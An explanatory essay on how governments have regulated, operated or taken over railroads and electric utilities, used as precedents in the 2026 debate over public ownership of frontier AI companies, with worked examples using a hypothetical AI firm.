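# Public takeover and regulation of transformative technologies as precedents for AI ownership

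## How a state can limit an owner's control of a technology

Governments have limited what private owners could do with important technologies. In the United States, they told railroads whom to carry and what to charge. They gave electric companies local monopolies and capped their earnings. They kept the radio spectrum public and licensed its use. They also used patented inventions without the patent holders' consent, and in 1946 they made atomic energy a federal monopoly. Britain bought out whole industries after the Second World War. In 2026, people began citing these episodes when arguing about who should control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

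One side of the debate starts from who pays for AI and who bears the risk. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan*, described the bargain that seemed to underlie the American AI boom, in which private investors would finance the work and take the risk, private companies would own the benefits at first, and government would regulate afterwards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) defends that bargain by arguing that creators, engineers and investors take risks because they want the rewards of success. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argued that AI companies build on accumulated knowledge, as almost everyone does, but add something important of their own that government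 has no right to expropriate.

On June 18, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to give the public half of the stock of the largest AI companies, on the grounds that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, Gioino (2026) recalled that the Post Office controlled the telephone network for part of the First World War, and concluded that every transformative communications technology in America has gone through private consolidation followed by a late political reckoning.

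Not all AI companies share their defenders' position on public ownership. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026) in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. The dispute is therefore partly about how much ownership the public should get and which parts of it.

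### Ownership as separate rights

American law schools teach ownership as a bundle of rights that several parties can hold at once, an idea that goes back to the legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld in 1913. Before then, lawyers tended to see property as a single power to control a thing. For a technology company, six rights matter most: to use the technology, exclude others from it, set prices, take the profits, sell the business, and decide what it builds next.

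Imagine a company, Larkfield, whose investors put in $10 billion to train a frontier model. Larkfield keeps the model's weights secret. Anyone with a copy of these learned numbers and enough computing power could run the model. Each year Larkfield sells a billion hours of use at $7 an hour, spends $4 billion on operations and keeps the remaining $3 billion. It turns away customers it does not want, chooses what its next model will be able to do, and is free to sell itself to a competitor.

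An owner's right to profits can be separated from the right to control a technology, and the argument from risk applies differently to each. If investors take risks for the sake of reward, that is a reason to let Larkfield keep its profits. Another argument is needed to show that the same people should decide, without anyone's permission, what the next model can do. Somin goes that far in The Volokh Conspiracy, where he counts control over use among the key elements of property rights. The critics' case also combines two claims that one could accept separately. Sanders wants an annual dividend for the public, which is a claim on profits, and voting shares that can block harmful decisions, which is a claim on control.

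### The instruments

**Nationalization** transfers ownership of a private business or asset to the state. All six of Larkfield's rights go with it. The state must still decide how to run the business. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes running the companies' research like national laboratories and their computing like water or power utilities. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, uses the word more loosely, calling outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". The narrow sense is more useful for comparing cases, because owning 5% of Larkfield's shares gives a government very different powers from owning all of them.

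Under **federal operation**, the government runs Larkfield without taking ownership, usually in wartime. Officials choose its customers, prices and projects. The shareholders keep their stock and can trade it, and they may receive a fixed payment in place of profits. When the emergency ends, they regain control of the company in whatever condition the government has left it.

**Licensing** forbids an activity without a government permit, which can carry conditions and expire. Larkfield might need a permit to release a model above a certain capability. It could still set its own prices and keep its profits, unless the permit's conditions limited them. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give three usual grounds for such rules: safety, preventing wasteful competition, and universal service. Wasteful competition occurred when rival railroads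 built expensive tracks, fought over price, and ended in bankruptcy or merger. Universal service is a concern because open competition draws companies to the customers who are cheapest to serve. A license can therefore protect its holder from rivals as well as restrict it.

A **common carrier** must by law serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. As a common carrier, Larkfield could not turn customers away. If it also sold a legal-research program that ran on its own model, it could not charge the maker of a rival program more than it charged its own division. Sitaraman and Narechania call equal pricing essential to the duty, because a company could otherwise shut out a customer by charging a prohibitive price. They also describe a blunter alternative, structural separation, which would bar Larkfield from the legal-research business. This is easier to enforce because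 a regulator need only check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

**Rate-of-return regulation** lets a company recover its costs plus a set percentage on its invested capital. Regulators often combine it with a duty to serve, especially where there is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several can. The basic formula is:

allowed revenue = costs + (rate of return × invested capital)

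If the regulator allows an 8% return, Larkfield may collect its $4 billion in costs plus 8% of $10 billion, or $4.8 billion. If sales stay the same, its price falls from $7 to $4.80 an hour and its profit falls from $3 billion to $800 million. The investors recover their costs and earn something on their capital, while customers get most of what had been profit. The regulator must also decide which spending counts toward the $10 billion, which gives it some say over what Larkfield builds.

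A **compulsory license** is legal permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. Suppose Larkfield has patented a training method and a competitor obtains a compulsory license for it. Larkfield can still use the method and collects the fee, but it can no longer stop the competitor from using it too. The license gives the competitor only permission to use the method, so Larkfield can keep its weights and unpublished know-how secret.

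**Public shareholding** makes the state a part-owner. Shares carry both money and votes, and supporters of public stakes disagree about which matters. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, want the public to have a say in how a few companies remake work and public discourse. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies might welcome a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent as political insurance, and warns that public ownership will politicize the models unless it is structurally passive. A state can also hold a "golden share", which gives it more control than its financial stake would. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, thinks this kind of control is the main attraction, partly because the money is uncertain. AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that wanted cash would have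 to sell part of its stake.

How the state gets its shares also matters. If Larkfield has 100 million shares and a law makes it issue another 100 million to the government for free, the existing shareholders keep all their shares, but their claim on the $3 billion profit falls from all of it to half. Opponents see a conflict of interest however the state acquires its stake. Michael Bloomberg argued in a column, reported by Roytburg, that Washington would change from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive. The Cato Institute (2026) would keep the roles separate, with the government regulating, markets allocating capital and private companies developing the technology.

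The table shows what each instrument does to Larkfield's six rights in its ordinary form. Actual laws often combine several.

| Instrument | Use | Exclude others | Set prices | Take profits | Sell | Decide what to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Federal operation | Lost for a time | Lost for a time | Lost for a time | Fixed payment instead | Kept | Lost for a time |
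| Licensing | Needs a permit | Kept | Usually kept | Usually kept | May need approval | Within the permit's terms |
| Common-carrier duties | Kept | Lost as to customers | Limited | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Rate-of-return regulation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Capped | Kept | Partly limited |
| Compulsory license | Kept | Lost for the patent | Limited for the license fee | Fee from the licensee | Kept | Kept |
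| Public shareholding (minority) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Shared | Kept | Shared, or subject to veto |

A government can also compete with the owner while leaving all six rights intact. Sitaraman and Narechania call this a public option, a service that the state offers at a set price alongside private ones, as public schools coexist with private schools.

### Regulating property and taking it

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Owners normally receive nothing when a new rule merely makes their property less valuable.

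In outline, the government must pay an owner when it acquires the property, but not when the owner keeps the property under a rule. Suppose Congress forbids all AI companies to sell models that can help design dangerous viruses, and Larkfield loses customers worth $500 million a year. Congress owes Larkfield nothing, because this is regulation and Larkfield still has its weights, its buildings and its other customers. If the Army instead occupies one of Larkfield's data centers, worth $200 million, and runs its own programs there, that is a taking and the government must pay, even though Larkfield's loss is smaller.

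There are two common reasons for compensating owners when a state seizes their property but not when it regulates it. First, almost every law costs some owner money, and a government that had to pay for each loss could hardly legislate. Second, a general rule spreads its burden over everyone in the same position, while a seizure makes one owner supply what the whole public will use, and compensation moves that cost to taxpayers.

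However, compensation replaces the value of the property without giving the owner a veto over the taking. If the government takes Larkfield for a public use and pays a fair price, the investors must accept the money. Even the strongest protection American law offers them here protects their investment better than their control.

Governments can tax owners without compensating them, and Sanders calls his transfer of stock a tax. Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that the label makes no difference, because the government would acquire the property itself and power over its use, and that seizing half a business is still a taking. Somin and the Washington Examiner article both object to Sanders's method, but Somin accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting dangerous uses of AI, and the article grants that the state has authority to regulate the technology.

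Owners can also agree to give up some ownership or control. The Trump administration turned grants already promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10% in the company, as Katherine Mangu-Ward recounts in Reason's *No one can control the future* (2026). An owner who freely agrees to such a deal has not suffered a taking, but a government can make refusal expensive by withholding subsidies and contracts.

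Some rules come close to being a taking even though they transfer nothing to the state. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block it. Musser (2026) warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that rules forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. For example, if a law made Larkfield publish its weights, officials would seize nothing, but Larkfield could never again exclude anyone from them.

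### What a precedent can prove

People who cite the telephone or the power grid in an argument about AI may be claiming that a form of control is lawful, that it is workable, or that it is fair, and each claim needs different evidence. A statute that survived in court is evidence that similar control is lawful in similar circumstances, but a wartime law may be a poor guide to what is lawful in peacetime. Showing that control worked requires knowing what happened to prices, investment and safety, and having some idea of what would have happened without it. Neither kind of evidence settles what owners or the public deserved. When the federal government condemned land for the Norris Dam in Tennessee, Gioino notes, property owners received some compensation while sharecroppers and tenant farmers received nothing, and the project's legality does not make that division fair.

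Avi-Yonah mostly uses history in the first way. He draws on the historian William Novak, who traced how American lawmakers extended the idea of the public utility from transport and energy to hotels, ice plants and milk. This is good evidence that American law has tolerated broad control of private business, but not that the control did any good.

Schneier and Sanders argue that public development of technology can work, citing public institutions that produced innovations in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, argues that state control over technology has historically damaged competition, innovation and speech. Listing successes and failures will not settle the disagreement, because each side can add more examples.

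Sanders cites the public wealth funds of Norway and Alaska to argue that a public claim on AI is fair. The Washington Examiner article replies that those funds grew from natural resources the state already controlled. This objection has force because the comparison supports a public claim on AI only to someone who already accepts that human knowledge is a public resource like oil under public land, which is the point in dispute.

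Railroads, electric utilities, radio, patents and atomic energy are also a biased sample, because a state acted in every case. They can show how control works but not how often it was needed. In Reason, Mangu-Ward describes a case where the state did not act. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed treating Facebook and other large platforms as utilities. Congress did not do it, and the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Mangu-Ward suspects that utility status would have made Facebook's dominance permanent. Nobody can test that, but the decline does show that a company that looks like permanent infrastructure may not last.

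### Five questions for each case

To compare the cases one has to ask the same things of each:

1. What did the state take?
2. What did the owners keep?
3. What did the state pay?
4. What followed?
5. What did the state later reverse?

The answers to the first two questions need to name particular rights. "The government took over Larkfield" could describe a purchase of the whole company or two years of federal operation, a difference that matters greatly to shareholders. For payment, the amount, who set it and who received it all matter. Regulated companies may receive no money but still gain something valuable, such as protection from competitors.

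The effects of the controls are the hardest to establish, because many of the controls coincided with wars, recessions and new inventions. A control can also be only partly reversible. If officials ran Larkfield for two years and published its weights, they could hand back the buildings, the shares and the right to set prices, but they could not make the weights secret again.

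## Railroads: open service, price control and wartime federal operation

Railroads were the first American industry the federal government regulated. Between 1887 and 1920 Congress imposed common-carrier duties on them, let a commission cap their prices, paid for the government to run them in wartime, and claimed a share of their highest profits. Private companies held legal title to the tracks and trains throughout.

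### What shippers complained of

In the decades after the Civil War, railroads usually had competitors between large cities but not in small towns, so they cut prices on the big-city routes and raised them elsewhere. They also paid rebates to their biggest customers, so two merchants could pay different prices to send the same goods over the same line. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, farmers suffered most, because they shipped too little to bargain for a better rate.

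Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) that sending grain from a farm town to Chicago or Minneapolis could cost twice as much per unit of weight as a longer trip on a route with competing carriers.

Federal subsidies to the railroads made shippers' grievance over rates worse. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 and its amendments, the government gave companies alternate one-mile sections of land along their track and low-interest 30-year loans. The land rose in value when the trains arrived, and the companies borrowed more from private investors against the same assets. Wheeler writes that the government obtained low rates for its own freight and passengers in return. It asked for nothing for ordinary shippers, some of whom had bought their farms from the same railroad that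 overcharged them.

Wheeler concludes that infrastructure built with public support must be open to the public on fair terms, and he applies this to AI data centers. Railroad history only partly supports him, because most companies built their lines without federal land and Congress eventually imposed the same duties on all railroads. Subsidies explain some of the public anger, but regulating companies that had received no public support required another legal justification.

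### A business "affected with a public interest"

That reason came from a case about grain. In the 1870s a farmers' movement called the Grange won influence in Western and Southern legislatures, and several states began to cap what railroads and warehouses could charge. Illinois passed a law in 1871 for Chicago's grain elevators, warehouses where steam machinery lifted grain out of railroad cars, stored it in bins and loaded it onto ships. Owners could charge at most 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each fifteen days after that. They also had to get a license from a county court and post a $10,000 bond.

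Munn & Scott leased a site in 1862 and built a grain elevator with its "own capital and means", according to the agreed facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois*. The firm operated without a license and charged more than the legal maximum, and an Illinois court fined it $100. Its lawyers argued that the state had deprived it of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

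The justices ruled for Illinois by 7 to 2 on March 1, 1877. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. English and American lawmakers had long used this principle to cap the charges of ferries, inns, bakers and common carriers. Waite thought it also applied to Chicago's elevators, which handled grain from seven or eight Western states on its way to the Atlantic coast. The city's fourteen elevators had about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all and agreed on prices every January, which Waite thought could amount to a "virtual" monopoly.

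Munn & Scott had invested in their grain elevator nine years before the law existed, at their own risk and expecting to set their own prices. Waite held that this investment gave them no right to control those prices. He reasoned that anyone who opens a business to public use accepts from the start that a legislature may regulate it, and can escape regulation by closing the business. But the building was good for little else besides handling grain, so closing would have meant losing most of the investment. Waite conceded that legislatures might abuse their power to regulate, and told owners to seek protection at the polls.

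One of the two objections in Justice Stephen Field's dissent was that the principle had no limit. The public also has an interest in houses, cloth and books, he argued, so a legislature could fix every rent in the state. This is a fair criticism of Waite's broadest language, but Waite could also rely on the narrower fact that a grain shipper in Chicago faced nine firms with one price list, whereas a tenant could choose among many landlords.

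Field also objected that property is valuable because of its use and the income from it, so a state that leaves an owner with the title but forces him to charge less than his costs has deprived him of the property as surely as if it had evicted him. The Court moved toward this view in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), which held that a state could regulate a railroad's rates but had to let it earn a fair return on the value of its property. According to the introduction to an online edition of *Munn v. Illinois*, Waite extended his doctrine to railroads in other cases, and later decisions closer to Field's view weakened it.

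### The Interstate Commerce Commission

States could not regulate the railroads alone. The National Archives describes their railroad commissions as ineffective, incompetent and sometimes corrupt. In the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Supreme Court also struck down an Illinois law against charging more for short trips than for long ones, because only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Congress had not yet done so, although its members had introduced more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The article *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* credits a Senate investigation, the Cullom Report of 1886, with persuading Congress to act.

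The statute of February 4, 1887, the U.S. Congress' *An act to regulate commerce*, put these duties on railroads that carried goods or passengers across state lines:

- Charge prices that are "reasonable and just".
- Charge every customer the same for the same service under similar conditions, with no secret rebates.
- Give no person, town or kind of goods an unreasonable advantage.
- Charge no more for a short trip than for a longer one that includes it, under similar conditions, unless regulators allow an exception.
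- Make no agreements with competitors to share freight or earnings, a practice called pooling.
- Publish all prices, and give ten days' notice before raising them.

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these duties. The President appointed its five members, and the Senate confirmed them. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could own railroad stocks or bonds. The commission could summon witnesses and demand company records. Customers could complain to the commission or sue for damages in federal court.

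Common carriage in this form meant equal service for customers, so a grain merchant could demand the price that a rival merchant paid. Railroads also had to exchange traffic with connecting lines, but the statute expressly exempted them from sharing their tracks or terminals with another carrier, so a new competitor still had to build its own railroad. Proposals to make AI companies common carriers raise the same question of whether companies must only serve customers equally or must also help competitors.

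The owners still kept their profits and decided where to build. For a time they also kept most of their power over prices, because the commission could reject an unjust rate but could not replace it. If it rejected a charge of 30 cents, the railroad could try 29 cents and wait for another complaint. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the commission had no power to set rates. The Court also let railroads cite competition as a reason to charge more for shorter trips than for longer ones, which greatly weakened the rule against doing so.

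The law's aims were also in tension. The ban on pooling pushed railroads to compete on price, but the rule on short trips made competing more expensive, because a company that cut its price between two cities to match a rival might also have to cut its prices for every small town on the way. The National Archives judges the act not very effective in practice, though it counts the annual reports and the ban on special rates as relative successes.

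The Hepburn Act of 1906, which President Theodore Roosevelt championed, gave the commission real power over prices. The commission could now set a maximum rate in response to a complaint, and the railroad had to obey unless a court intervened. The commission could also prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, a power the U.S. Supreme Court treated as settled law in *Kansas City Southern Ry. Co. v. United States* (1913). Regulators could hardly judge whether a price was reasonable if every company defined its costs differently.

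The Hepburn Act made interstate oil pipelines common carriers and subjected them to rate regulation, according to FERC's *Interstate Commerce Act* (2020), a compilation by the federal energy regulator. The act's "commodities clause" also barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Several railroads owned coal mines, and an independent mine could not easily compete with the company that hauled its coal. The clause was an early version of the structural separation that Sitaraman and Narechania describe.

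Four years later Congress let the commission suspend proposed price increases while it investigated them. From then on, a railroad whose costs were rising needed the commission's consent to charge more.

### Federal operation from 1917 to 1920

The First World War overloaded this system. Export freight had been moving toward the Atlantic ports since 1914. When the United States joined the war in 1917, the Army gave its own shipments priority and filled the port terminals with them. Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* reports that, as a result, loaded cars sat at the docks and empty ones did not go back for more freight. By November 1917 the country was short of roughly 150,000 freight cars. The companies had formed a Railroads' War Board to run their lines as one system, but antitrust law hindered the effort. The ICC had also refused their request for a rate increase.

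Rail workers threatened to strike in 1916, and Congress responded with a law giving some of them an eight-hour day. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in March 1917 in *Wilson v. New*, reasoning that rail transport was "in one aspect a public business" whose continued operation mattered to society.

On December 26, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson issued Proclamation 1419, which put the railroads under federal control from December 28. He relied on the Army Appropriation Act of 1916, which let a president take over transport systems in wartime. That gave him a statutory basis that President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Wilson made William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, Director General of Railroads, and the existing company presidents stayed on as McAdoo's agents. The companies kept their title and their stock, so this was federal operation, although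 the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation’s railroads* (2021) calls it nationalization.

Congress set the payment terms almost twelve weeks after the seizure, in the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918. Each company could receive a yearly payment, called the "standard return", of up to its average annual operating income over the three years that ended on June 30, 1917. For example, a railroad that had averaged $10 million would get $10 million a year. If it earned $13 million under federal control, the government kept the extra $3 million. If it earned only $6 million, the government made up the missing $4 million.

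Burns reports that owners thought these three years were a bad sample, because companies with more than 40,000 miles of line were in default or bankruptcy by 1915. But the last two years included profits from the wartime boom. Congress also let the President agree to a different sum where the average was plainly unfair, for example because a new line had only just opened. A company that rejected the government's offer could take up to 90% of the estimated amount and argue for the rest before a board of three referees, and then in the Court of Claims.

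The President could now set freight rates and passenger fares. The ICC could hear complaints about them but could not suspend them while it did so. Companies needed his approval to issue stocks or bonds, or to pay dividends above their usual rate. He could also order a company to extend its line or buy equipment, and charge the company the cost plus interest (U.S. Congress, 1918). In exchange, the company received an extra return on the money it spent and could claim compensation if the project caused a loss.

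Control and financial risk therefore moved to the government together, though not completely. Shareholders no longer gained or lost from the railroad's daily performance, much like landlords who collect a fixed rent. But they still owned whatever property the government returned when federal operation ended, including improvements that officials had ordered at the company's expense.

Congress required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the proclamation of a ratified peace treaty, each in "substantially as good repair" as when it was taken over. Congress also declared the law an emergency measure that did not prejudge any future policy on ownership. The deadline and the declaration reassured investors who feared that a temporary seizure would become permanent.

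McAdoo's agency, the United States Railroad Administration, stopped treating the lines as competitors. Michael Martorelli describes its methods in Financial History (2024). Where two companies each had a single track between the same places, officials ran them as one double-track line. They let shippers load freight only after someone had confirmed that it could be unloaded promptly at its destination. They sent more exports through Southern ports, cut passenger train mileage by more than 10%, and replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 shared ones. The Pennsylvania Railroad had to open its New York terminal to other companies' trains, a kind of sharing that Congress had declined to require in 1887.

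The agency moved more than 6.4 million soldiers. Martorelli writes that it turned a shortage of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 into a slight surplus a year later by pooling equipment and redistributing 850,000 cars. The comparison somewhat overstates what the agency achieved, because the war ended in November 1918. Burns, citing the economist William Cunningham, also notes that freight traffic was only about 1.8% higher in 1918 than in 1917, though the railroads carried it with fewer miles of train travel. Officials mainly got more out of existing equipment. They ordered about 100,000 standard freight cars and some 1,850 standard locomotives, but the first locomotive was not ready until July 1918.

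Cooperation weakened after the armistice. In 1919 the agency let shippers choose their own routes again and allowed partly filled cars to run. It also had to deal with a recession and strikes by engine-house workers and coal miners.

Congress put $500 million into a revolving fund in 1918 and had to add to it in 1919 and 1920. The Treasury's net loss is usually estimated at about $1.1 billion. Much of this loss reflects a choice about who should pay, rather than government inefficiency. Wages and other costs rose quickly during the war. McAdoo raised freight rates by at least 25% in 1918, but this did not cover the higher costs, and the government did not raise rates again before it gave the lines back. Taxpayers therefore paid part of the shippers' bills until August 1920, when the ICC allowed increases of between 25% and 40%, depending on the region.

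The 21-month period for returning the railroads never began, because the Senate did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles. McAdoo and his successor, Walker Hines, asked for five more years of federal control to test unified operation in peacetime. Rail unions wanted permanent public ownership, and the companies wanted their lines back. Congress sided with the companies, and federal control ended at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, after 26 months.

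Burns writes that the companies found worn rails and postponed repairs when they regained control, despite the government's promise. According to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration [USRA]*, settlement agreements with the companies continued until 1931, and the government did not abolish the agency until 1939. The government left the railroads under private management when the country entered the Second World War.

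### Half of earnings above 6%

Before the war, Congress had mostly tried to stop railroads from charging too much. By 1920 it was also worried that they would earn too little to maintain their lines. The *Transportation Act of 1920* directed the ICC to set rates so that the railroads as a group, nationally or by region, could earn a fair return on their property. For the first two years this was 5.5%, plus up to half a percentage point for improvements. Electric utilities later worked under a similar formula. In exchange, the ICC gained authority over issuing new stocks and bonds, building new lines and abandoning old ones. Owners thus lost much of the freedom to decide what to build that the act of 1887 had left them.

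Rates that gave the railroads a fair return as a group would give some of them much more than others. Two railroads serving the same cities had to charge about the same price, or customers would all choose the cheaper one. A price high enough to keep a poorly placed railroad in business would therefore give a well-placed one a large profit. Congress added the recapture clause to deal with this. When a railroad earned more than 6% on the value of its property, it had to pay half of the excess to the ICC and put the other half into a reserve fund that the railroad kept.

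For example, two competing lines might each own property worth $100 million and together earn $11 million, a 5.5% return, with one line much better placed than the other.

| | Strong line | Weak line |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $9 million | $2 million |
| Return on property | 9% | 2% |
| Income above 6% | $3 million | None |
| Paid to the ICC | $1.5 million | None |
| Added to its own reserve | $1.5 million | None |
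| Left to use freely | $6 million | $2 million |

The commission could instead have lowered prices until the strong line earned just 6%. But if both lines carried the same amount of freight, that would have cost each line $3 million and turned the weak line's $2 million profit into a $1 million loss.

The strong line could draw on its reserve only to pay dividends, interest or rent in years when it earned less than 6%. Once the reserve reached 5% of the value of the line's property, here $5 million, the line could spend its half of any further excess as it liked. At $1.5 million a year, the reserve would reach that level in the fourth year. The ICC's half went into a fund that leased equipment to railroads and lent them money at 6% interest, so the weak line could borrow some of its rival's profits but had to repay them.

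As a concession to investors who took new risks, Congress let a company that built a new line ask to keep all of the excess earnings from it for up to ten years.

The Dayton-Goose Creek Railway, a small Texas company, refused to pay and challenged recapture as unconstitutional. It had exceeded the 6% limit by $21,666.24 in ten months of 1920 and by $33,766.98 in 1921, so the government's half came to $27,716.61. Nineteen other railroads filed briefs in its support. In *Dayton-Goose Creek Ry. Co. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld recapture. It held that a railroad had no constitutional right to more than a fair return, however financially strong or economical it was. It also held that recapture was not a taking, because the railroad had only ever held the excess in trust for the government. The Court observed that the company would still have a return of about 8% on its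 reported property value, which did not seem confiscatory.

The justices' reasoning is easiest to accept when the excess comes from regulation itself. In the example above, the strong line earns 9% partly because the commission keeps prices high enough for the weak line. The reasoning is harder to accept when a company earns more because it is better run. If the strong line saved another $1 million by scheduling its trains more carefully, it would have to give half to the commission. The ruling covers both cases. Although investors had paid for the railroad and risked their money on it, the law entitled them to a reasonable return, not to everything the business could earn.

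Recapture was difficult to collect because the ICC first had to value each railroad's property. If a railroad with $9 million in income has property worth $100 million, it earns $3 million more than the 6% limit allows. If the same property is worth $150 million, the railroad owes nothing. The ICC assessed the St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway's excess income for 1923 at $110,409.22 (*St. Louis & O'F. Ry. Co. v. United States*). The company said that the ICC had undervalued its property by paying too little attention to what it would cost to rebuild at current prices. In 1929 the Supreme Court agreed and threw out the ICC's order, which put the commission's other valuations in doubt.

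By then the Depression was about to wipe out most of those profits. Congress retroactively repealed recapture in the Emergency Railroad Transportation Act of 1933, and the railroads that had paid got their money back.

### Whether regulation served the railroads or starved them

Historians disagree about who benefited from this control. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that many railroad executives had wanted federal regulation. Rate wars were ruining their companies, and private agreements to maintain prices kept failing because each company had a reason to cheat. A federal commission could hold prices steady and protect the companies from more hostile state governments. Kolko's account has become a standard example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

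This view has some support. Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act* likewise attributes the 1887 law partly to railroad owners who saw regulation as the only way to stop ruinous competition. A ban on rebates also suited railroads tired of paying them to powerful customers. But the law banned pooling, the protection from competition that the companies most wanted. Railroad interests also fought the Hepburn Act hard, according to the National Constitution Center. The industry's opposition to the main provisions makes it difficult to describe these laws as its own.

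Albro Martin reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Enterprise Denied* (1971). He argued that after 1906 the ICC held rates down while wages and prices rose. Railroads became a poor investment, so they could not raise enough money for new track, terminals and equipment. On this account, the breakdown of 1917 resulted from a decade of regulation, and the government then took over an industry it had helped to weaken. The National Constitution Center also links rate caps to railroad bankruptcies.

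Martin's argument is the stronger one for the years just before the war. A captured commission would have approved the industry's requests for higher rates, but the ICC rejected a general increase in 1911 and allowed only part of another in 1914. His explanation of the wartime crisis is less convincing. Some of the largest bankruptcies followed reckless expansion and financial scheming by the railroads' own managers. In 1918, officials also relieved the car shortage largely by moving existing cars to where they were needed, which suggests that coordination was at least as urgent a problem as capital.

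Regulatory capture fits the later history better. In 1935, when trucks were taking business from the railroads, Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC with the railroads' support. For the next 45 years, the commission limited entry into trucking and restrained price competition.

### Loosening control after 1980

The railroads declined despite government protection. Regulators were slow to approve price changes and often made companies keep unprofitable routes open. Passengers and freight moved to highways that governments had built. Penn Central, the largest railroad in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970, and in 1976 a government-backed company called Conrail took over its lines and those of several other bankrupt railroads.

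Congress gave most pricing decisions back to the railroads in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980. They could set their own rates wherever they faced effective competition, sign private contracts with customers, and abandon unprofitable routes more easily. The Interstate Commerce Commission could still limit a railroad's rate if the railroad dominated the market and charged well above its variable costs, the costs that rise with the amount of freight it carries.

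The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC in 1996, calculated that the average rate fell by about 45% between 1984 and 1999 after inflation. Productivity rose faster than rates fell. Annual output per worker at the largest railroads more than quadrupled, from 2 million ton-miles in 1980 to 8.7 million in 2000 (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). Over those two decades, their workforce shrank from about 458,000 to about 168,000, while the freight they moved grew from about 919 billion ton-miles a year to about 1,466 billion.

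The Staggers Act accounts for only part of this change. Congress deregulated trucking in the same year, which forced railroads to compete harder. Coal traffic shifted toward long, efficient trips from Wyoming, and the companies sold many minor routes to smaller firms whose workers are not in these totals. Even so, the size and timing of the change make it hard to argue that the old controls were still helping customers as a whole.

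The benefits were uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2006 that coal rates had fallen sharply since 1985 while grain rates had risen. Mergers reduced the number of large railroads from about 40 in 1980 to seven in 2005. Many grain shippers still had only one railroad within reach, as their predecessors had in the 1870s. They can still challenge an excessive rate before the Surface Transportation Board, and railroads retain a common carrier's duty to provide service on reasonable request.

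## Electric utilities: regulated monopoly and public ownership

The head of Chicago's electric company asked for price control, which railroads had mostly resisted. From 1907, American states gave electric companies exclusive territories, required them to serve everyone there, and set their prices. Most Americans still buy electricity on these terms. Some governments preferred to own the business. Many American cities ran their own systems, the federal government built a large one in the Tennessee Valley, and Britain nationalized its whole industry in 1947, then began selling it in 1990.

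### Why one company was cheaper than two

An electric company must run wires down every street before it can sell anything. Suppose the wires for a town of 20,000 households cost $6 million a year, however many households connect, and generating each household's power costs another $300 a year. One company can cover its costs by charging each household $600 a year. If two companies each wire the whole town and split the customers evenly, each has to charge $900.

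Competition would be unlikely to keep the price at $600. Either company gains by winning another household at any price above $300, so a price war would probably end in bankruptcy or merger, as it did among rival railroads. The surviving company would have a natural monopoly and could charge far more than $600, because customers would have no other supplier.

Generators also cost less per customer when more customers shared them. Offices use most of their power during the day and homes in the evening. If each group needs at most 10 megawatts, two companies serving one group each need 20 megawatts of generators in total, while one company serving both might need only 13. Samuel Insull, a former secretary to Thomas Edison who ran Chicago Edison, built his business on combining customers who used power at different times.

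*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares large investor-owned American utilities between 2015 and 2024 and finds that those with larger sales still tend to have lower average costs. This is only a correlation, and it does not show that every part of the business is a natural monopoly. Starting in the 1990s, many states let independent companies compete to generate power but kept the local wires under a regulated monopoly. Economists have not found that this change clearly lowered household bills.

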